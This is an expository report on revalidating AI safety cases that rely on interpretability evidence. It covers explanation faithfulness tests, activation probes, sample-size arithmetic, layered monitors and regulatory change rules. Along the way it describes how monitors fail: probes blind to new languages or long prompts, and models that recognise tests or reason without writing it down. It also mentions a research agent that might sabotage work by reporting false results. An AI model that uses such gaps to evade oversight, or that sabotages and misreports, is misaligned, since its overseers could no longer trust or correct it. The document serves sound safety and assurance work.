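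Decker and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets with eight kinds of damage, such as fog and spatter. They restored parts of the images and measured how well each method's scores predicted the recovery in performance. The correlation was 0.25 to 0.82 for their method and −0.01 to 0.32 for one that compared ordinary Shapley values before and after the damage. So a large change in a feature's attribution was a poor guide to whether that feature had caused the drop in performance. The damage never changed the right answer, which favored their method's main assumption.

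*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides a change in a model's performance among the processes that generate the data. For a loan, these might be the distribution of income, how debt depends on income, and how default depends on both. The method reweights the old data to estimate the model's performance under every combination of old and new processes. It then uses the Shapley formula to calculate each process's share of the total change.

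The analyst has to know which variables cause which, because the data alone may not show this. In one example, a model predicts y as a fixed multiple of x. The model's error can increase by the same amount whether x causes y and the average of x has risen, or y causes x and the average of y has risen, even though the source of the problem is different. The method also requires old data that cover the range of the new data, and outcomes from the new population. A lender could therefore use it to diagnose a problem after borrowers default, but not as an early warning.

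### Testing the explanation directly

An alarm based on attributions shows that the attributions have changed, not that they have become unfaithful. Suppose applicants' mean income rises from 60 to 80 thousand, with a standard deviation of 20 thousand, and the lender keeps its old reference population. Income's attributions shift by one standard deviation, and the detector's AUC reaches about 0.76. But the linear Shapley formula still gives every applicant the correct attribution relative to that reference population.

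An unfaithful explanation can also stay constant. If a faulty tool gave every applicant the same three reasons with the same scores, the AUC would remain at 0.5 however the model or the population changed.

To test faithfulness, the lender can take a sample of recent applicants, replace the features that the explanation names with values from other recent applicants, and record how far each score moves. It then repeats the test with the same number of randomly chosen features. If the explanation is faithful, the named features should move the scores more. Ozechi's fraud study used a similar test.

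The lender's model in the first section scored applicants with long credit records by their missed payments and those with short records by their income. Suppose replacing the feature the model uses for an applicant changes the score by 0.10 on average, and replacing the other feature has no effect. According to the old explanation, missed payments matter most.

| Feature replaced | Source population (10% short records) | Target population (60% short records) |
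|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| One of the two features at random | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Top feature in each applicant's own attribution | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the target population, missed payments move the scores less than a randomly chosen feature does, so the general explanation is out of date, but the individual attributions are still faithful. An alarm based on attributions would probably have gone off, but it would not have distinguished an outdated general explanation from unfaithful individual attributions.

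The lender should also compare the named features with others closely correlated with them, as Blattner and colleagues did, because random features can be too weak a comparison. Replacing features can create unrealistic applicants, so the lender should check that the results do not depend heavily on how it chooses the new values. The test needs no outcomes, so the lender can run it every month.

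## Revalidating a safety case that rests on interpretability findings

A lender can test each month whether an explanation still fits recent applicants. Someone then has to decide what the lender can still claim based on that explanation. In a safety case, that decision can affect the whole argument that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot perform this harmful task". Evidence is an established fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. Developers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each one.

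Interpretability findings serve as evidence in a safety case. Lee and colleagues call this mechanistic evidence and consider it most useful for explaining what caused a failure and for arguing that a model's abilities are limited. Few safety cases use it so far. Of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, six explicitly used mechanistic evidence, while about 40 used the results of tests and user studies.

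Suppose a company sells an assistant that writes code, and claims that the assistant will rarely help with a cyberattack. It supports this claim with two findings. A probe on the model's activations missed at most 5% of harmful requests in tests, and the company blocks whatever the probe flags. In an ablation study, the company found that the model's refusals depend on a small set of attention heads, and that removing other components didn't affect them. The company obtained both results on English prompts of under 10,000 tokens, written by employees and paid testers. It now plans to open the assistant to the public.

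### The premise that carries evidence to a new population

The company's argument that the probe will miss at most 5% of harmful requests from the public has two premises. The first is that the probe misses at most 5% of the harmful requests in the company's tests. The second is that it will miss no larger a share of those from the public. The argument needs both, but the second is easy to leave out because the company has no test result to support it.

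*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses the term external validity for whether evidence about a system extends to the people, circumstances, periods and workflows involved when an institution uses it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes the assumption that it does in the safety case itself. The hypothetical developer has to defend two separate claims, either of which a reviewer can challenge directly: that the test requests represent real users' requests, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment.

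A test on a random sample from Q provides the best reason to accept the premise. Without one, developers often argue by analogy. Lee and colleagues give the example of a new diagnostic tool with the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. They warn that such analogies weaken as the systems or their settings diverge. The example also doesn't specify whether the two tools serve similar patients, and differences between patient populations mattered a great deal for the chest X-ray models.

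Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an argument of this kind. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. One of four supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes this unlikely in newer ones. The report lists as one limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would undermine the inference from earlier models, and the argument would then depend largely on the other three claims, which concern training and direct assessment of the new models.

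For the coding assistant, the ablation study depends on a stronger assumption than the probe does, because a single new kind of prompt that activates another component would make the study's claim false.

### Holding the error rate steady by continued training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to secure the premise by training the model throughout deployment. They imagine an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. During training, two copies of the model debate whether an answer is correct, a judge picks the winner, and the copies are rewarded accordingly.

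The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays it well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate will not drift above a limit ε during deployment.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The third claim is the transfer premise. To support it, the company also puts the agent's answers and actions through debate during deployment, and regularly retrains the model on the results. If the research questions change, the training changes with them. The company still has to show that it updates the model often enough and that the updates reach every copy.

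Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this support fails where even a few errors could cause great harm, because a correction would come too late. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error, so that it makes ten errors on average. It is very unlikely to commit sabotage that requires 50 wrong actions, but if one is enough, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. Where a few errors could do such harm, they suggest running the debate on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they are far from confident that this will work.

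Continued training can also make interpretability evidence outdated, because a probe that the company fitted to last month's activations may misread this month's. This could happen even if the company kept the error rate steady. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining their argument with others, including ones based on model internals. A developer that did so would have to retest the internal findings as the model changed.

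### Deciding which findings survive a change

Revalidation is much easier if the developer prepares for it before anything changes. For each finding, the developer should record the model version, the layer, the source and date of the inputs, their language and length, the tools available to the model, any threshold, the result, and the claim the result supports. Lee and colleagues found that many safety cases do not state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence is. The developer should also save the inputs, since rerunning them is the easiest check after an update.

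The next step is to list the changes that will trigger a review. For the coding assistant, these would include new groups of users, a new language, longer inputs, new tools and a new model version. New tools are included because an assistant that browses the web, for example, also reads text that none of its users wrote. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. A developer using such a model could run a fixed set of prompts every day to detect these updates. A drift alarm can also trigger a review, although it does not show which findings have failed.

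The developer then decides which findings need a new test.

| Finding about the coding assistant | Same model, new kind of input | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| These heads produce refusals on the tested prompts | Still true | Rerun the saved prompts |
| No other component matters for refusals | Test on the new inputs | Repeat the whole study |
| The probe misses at most 5% of harmful requests | Test on new harmful requests | Test again, probably after refitting |
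| The probe rarely flags harmless requests | Test on new harmless requests | Test again, probably after refitting |

When the inputs change, repeating the old test may not be enough. For example, if the company raises the limit on prompt length, it may have to redesign the probe, because averaging the probe's scores over a very long prompt can hide a harmful request.

The claim may also need new wording. Suppose the company adds a language that accounts for 3% of harmful requests. The probe could miss every harmful request in that language while its overall miss rate stayed below 5%. If the safety case is meant to cover speakers of that language, it needs a separate claim and test for them.

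### How many fresh cases a test needs

To retest the probe, the company needs harmful requests from Q that it has not used to fit the probe or choose the threshold. If the probe's true miss rate were 5%, the chance of no misses in n randomly chosen requests would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If the probe catches all 59, the company can state with 95% confidence that the probe misses at most 5% of harmful requests in Q.

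If the company wants to allow one miss, it needs the smallest n for which

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

which is 93. A larger test makes it less likely that a good probe will fail by bad luck, as the last column shows.

| Misses allowed | Harmful requests needed | Chance that a probe with a true miss rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The company has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it starts with 59 requests and extends the test to 93 after one miss, a probe with a true miss rate of 5% gets a second chance to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

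Finding the harmful requests is usually harder than testing them. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 590,000 inputs to include 59 harmful ones on average, and about 720,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least 59. People or a trusted classifier must label the whole sample. If they label only the inputs that the probe flagged, they will find only the harmful requests it caught, and its miss rate will appear to be zero.

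Reviewers can label fewer inputs if they first use a second filter that works differently from the probe. Suppose it selects 1% of inputs and these include 90% of the harmful ones. About one selected input in 111 is then harmful, so reviewers need to label only about 6,600 to find 59. But the result applies only to the kinds of request that the filter selects. If the probe missed 5% of the harmful inputs that the filter selects and all of the 10% that the filter misses, its overall miss rate would be 14.5%. The company also needs evidence for the 90% figure, and the filter's performance may also have changed with the population.

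### Constructed test cases

Because real harmful requests are rare, developers usually construct their own, as Google DeepMind did for its tests on long prompts, or pay testers to write them. A company can collect 59 positives in a day this way. But these cases form a third population, C, and the company needs a reason to believe that its result on C also holds for Q.

The density-ratio bound for surrogates applies here too, but it gives no assurance if Q contains a kind of request that nobody thought to construct.

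In a case study by Lee and colleagues, a pilot system used a language model in place of one of the two human reviewers who normally assess an Australian-style public tender. On 200 synthetic tenders, the reviews were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases with one human and the model, and in 3.0% with two humans. Lee and colleagues argue from this result that the new process is at least as reliable as the old one. The argument applies to real tenders only if the synthetic ones contain the same difficulties, such as missing documents or ambiguous prices.

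Constructed cases can also differ from real ones in ways that make the test too easy. If paid testers write all the harmful prompts and ordinary users write all the harmless ones, the probe may separate them by style, much as the COVID-19 detectors separated X-rays by source. The company can reduce this risk by having the same testers write harmless prompts on similar subjects.

The model may also process a test differently from a real request. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test even though its output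 didn't mention this. Other methods supported the finding. If a model recognizes constructed cases as tests, its activations and behavior on them may differ from those in deployment. Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility that this happens more often than the company believes.

A few real cases can provide a check. If the company has 12 recent harmful requests from the public and the probe catches all of them, the company can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 22%. That is too weak to support the 5% claim, but 12 cases would almost certainly reveal a collapse like that of the averaging probes on long prompts.

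OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a mixture of tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only those that somebody noticed. Audits of current traffic can find others if the auditors do not rely on the monitors' alarms to choose what to examine.

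### Narrowing the permitted use

If the probe fails a retest, the company can improve it and test it again on new cases. Until it passes, the company should restrict the assistant to uses that the evidence still supports. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case" for any claim they use to justify a consequential decision. It sets out the claim, the evidence and the limits of the claim's application. It also specifies what follows if the justification fails, which could be to narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected.

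Their example of a well-supported claim is that a model can detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors can see signs of the disease in such photographs, and the model identified it accurately when compared with eye specialists. This evidence supports using the model to detect the disease in photographs like those tested, but a clinic that wants to use it to guide referrals or treatment needs further evidence from its own setting.

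If the probe fails only on long inputs, the coding company can reject prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. A rule that only security professionals may use the assistant is harder to enforce, because the company has to check who its users are. Lee and colleagues require evidence that a developer can enforce the limits in a safety claim. They also describe systems that detect when they are outside their tested range and then stop, reduce their functions or hand over to a person. A developer who relies on such a system also needs evidence that the detector works.

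The company should also review the period between the change and the failed test. If it added a language in March and found in May that the probe missed most harmful requests in that language, it should search the stored conversations from those two months for requests it should have blocked.

The explanation cards of Günther and colleagues state the limits of a single explanation. In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant, and the explanation is that savings of 100 marks would reverse the decision. The card states that this advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account and keeps savings above 100 marks. Changes in housing or other loans would not affect the advice, but a new job or another dependent might. The card also describes other applicants who would receive the same advice. Günther and colleagues argue that the provider,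 who has access to the model, should work out these limits instead of leaving users to guess them.

The limits come from the decision tree itself, so they remain correct for a frozen model no matter who applies. They may no longer be correct after the model is retrained, so a lender that issues such cards should add an expiry date, which the example card lacks.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

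Lee and colleagues offer a template for systems that change often. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. The developer supports this claim by showing that it followed a set procedure for changes, that the new version is no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements from live use stay within preset limits. The live measurements resemble those in Cârlan and colleagues' proposal for "dynamic" safety cases, which link each claim to current data about the system. At most 10% of the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed link safety claims to monitoring during use.

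The template's standard for comparing versions is "no statistically significant degradation", which an update can meet in a small test even if the new version is much worse. Suppose the old probe missed 2 of 59 harmful requests and the new one misses 6 of another 59. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.27), so the update passes, but the data are compatible with a miss rate of up to 19% for the new probe. Another template in the same paper avoids this problem by requiring the developer to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any deterioration is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

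Clymer and colleagues add a deadline. Their hypothetical developer keeps paying a red team after release, forecasts the risk one month ahead, and repairs the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access before the forecast exceeds a limit. The month is an arbitrary stand-in for the time the developer needs to notice and correct a problem. A developer could schedule retests of interpretability findings in the same way. If collecting and labeling fresh cases takes six weeks and the user population can change substantially in four, the developer needs to start before the change or restrict use until it has the results.

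### US and EU rules on changes

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems. Mukundan and colleagues note that these include risk management, testing, data quality, accuracy and robustness. A provider must show in a conformity assessment that its system meets the requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

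US rules for medical devices also let manufacturers seek approval for planned changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. FDA guidance asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

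In both systems, a change to the product or its intended purpose triggers a new review. A hospital that keeps the same model but begins to treat much older patients may not trigger one, even though the model's explanations and error rates may no longer hold. The EU Act partly covers this case by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary, but Mukundan and colleagues report that its playbook recommends responding when a system is used outside validated conditions.

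Neither set of rules on changes is specifically about explanations. A manufacturer could retrain a model within its approved plan, confirm that accuracy is unchanged, and leave an outdated explanation in the instructions for doctors. To prevent this, the manufacturer could add a faithfulness test to the plan, with a minimum result that the retrained model's explanations must meet at each hospital.

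### How much weight the evidence can bear

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from a complete account of how networks work to research likely to help safety within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this research, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025. A developer who claims that no other component matters for refusals needs something close to a complete account, which is no longer either team's main goal.

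Developers still have good reasons to use such monitors, because the alternatives are becoming weaker. Some monitors read a model's reasoning, which works only if the model writes it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. It also says that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, which is true of probes too.

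Interpretability tools have also revealed problems that developers could then confirm. In addition to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. Automated investigators with access to the method did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

These successes support using interpretability to look for problems more than using it to show that there are none, so a finding can justify an investigation without justifying a release. If a probe flags a harmful request, a person can read the request and check. If it flags nothing, the company has to rely on the probe's miss rate, which may have changed with the population.

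Using several monitors reduces reliance on each one. At OpenAI, activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25%. But if both fail on the same requests, such as those in an unfamiliar language, together they can still miss 5%. If the second layer examines only what the first one flags, it can correct false alarms but can't catch harmful requests that the first layer missed.

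Layers whose misses were independent in one population can miss the same harmful requests in another, so developers need to retest the layers together. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the combined system misses at most 0.25% of harmful requests, they would need to test it on 1,197 new harmful requests and find no misses. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, collecting that many would take a random sample of about 12 million inputs.
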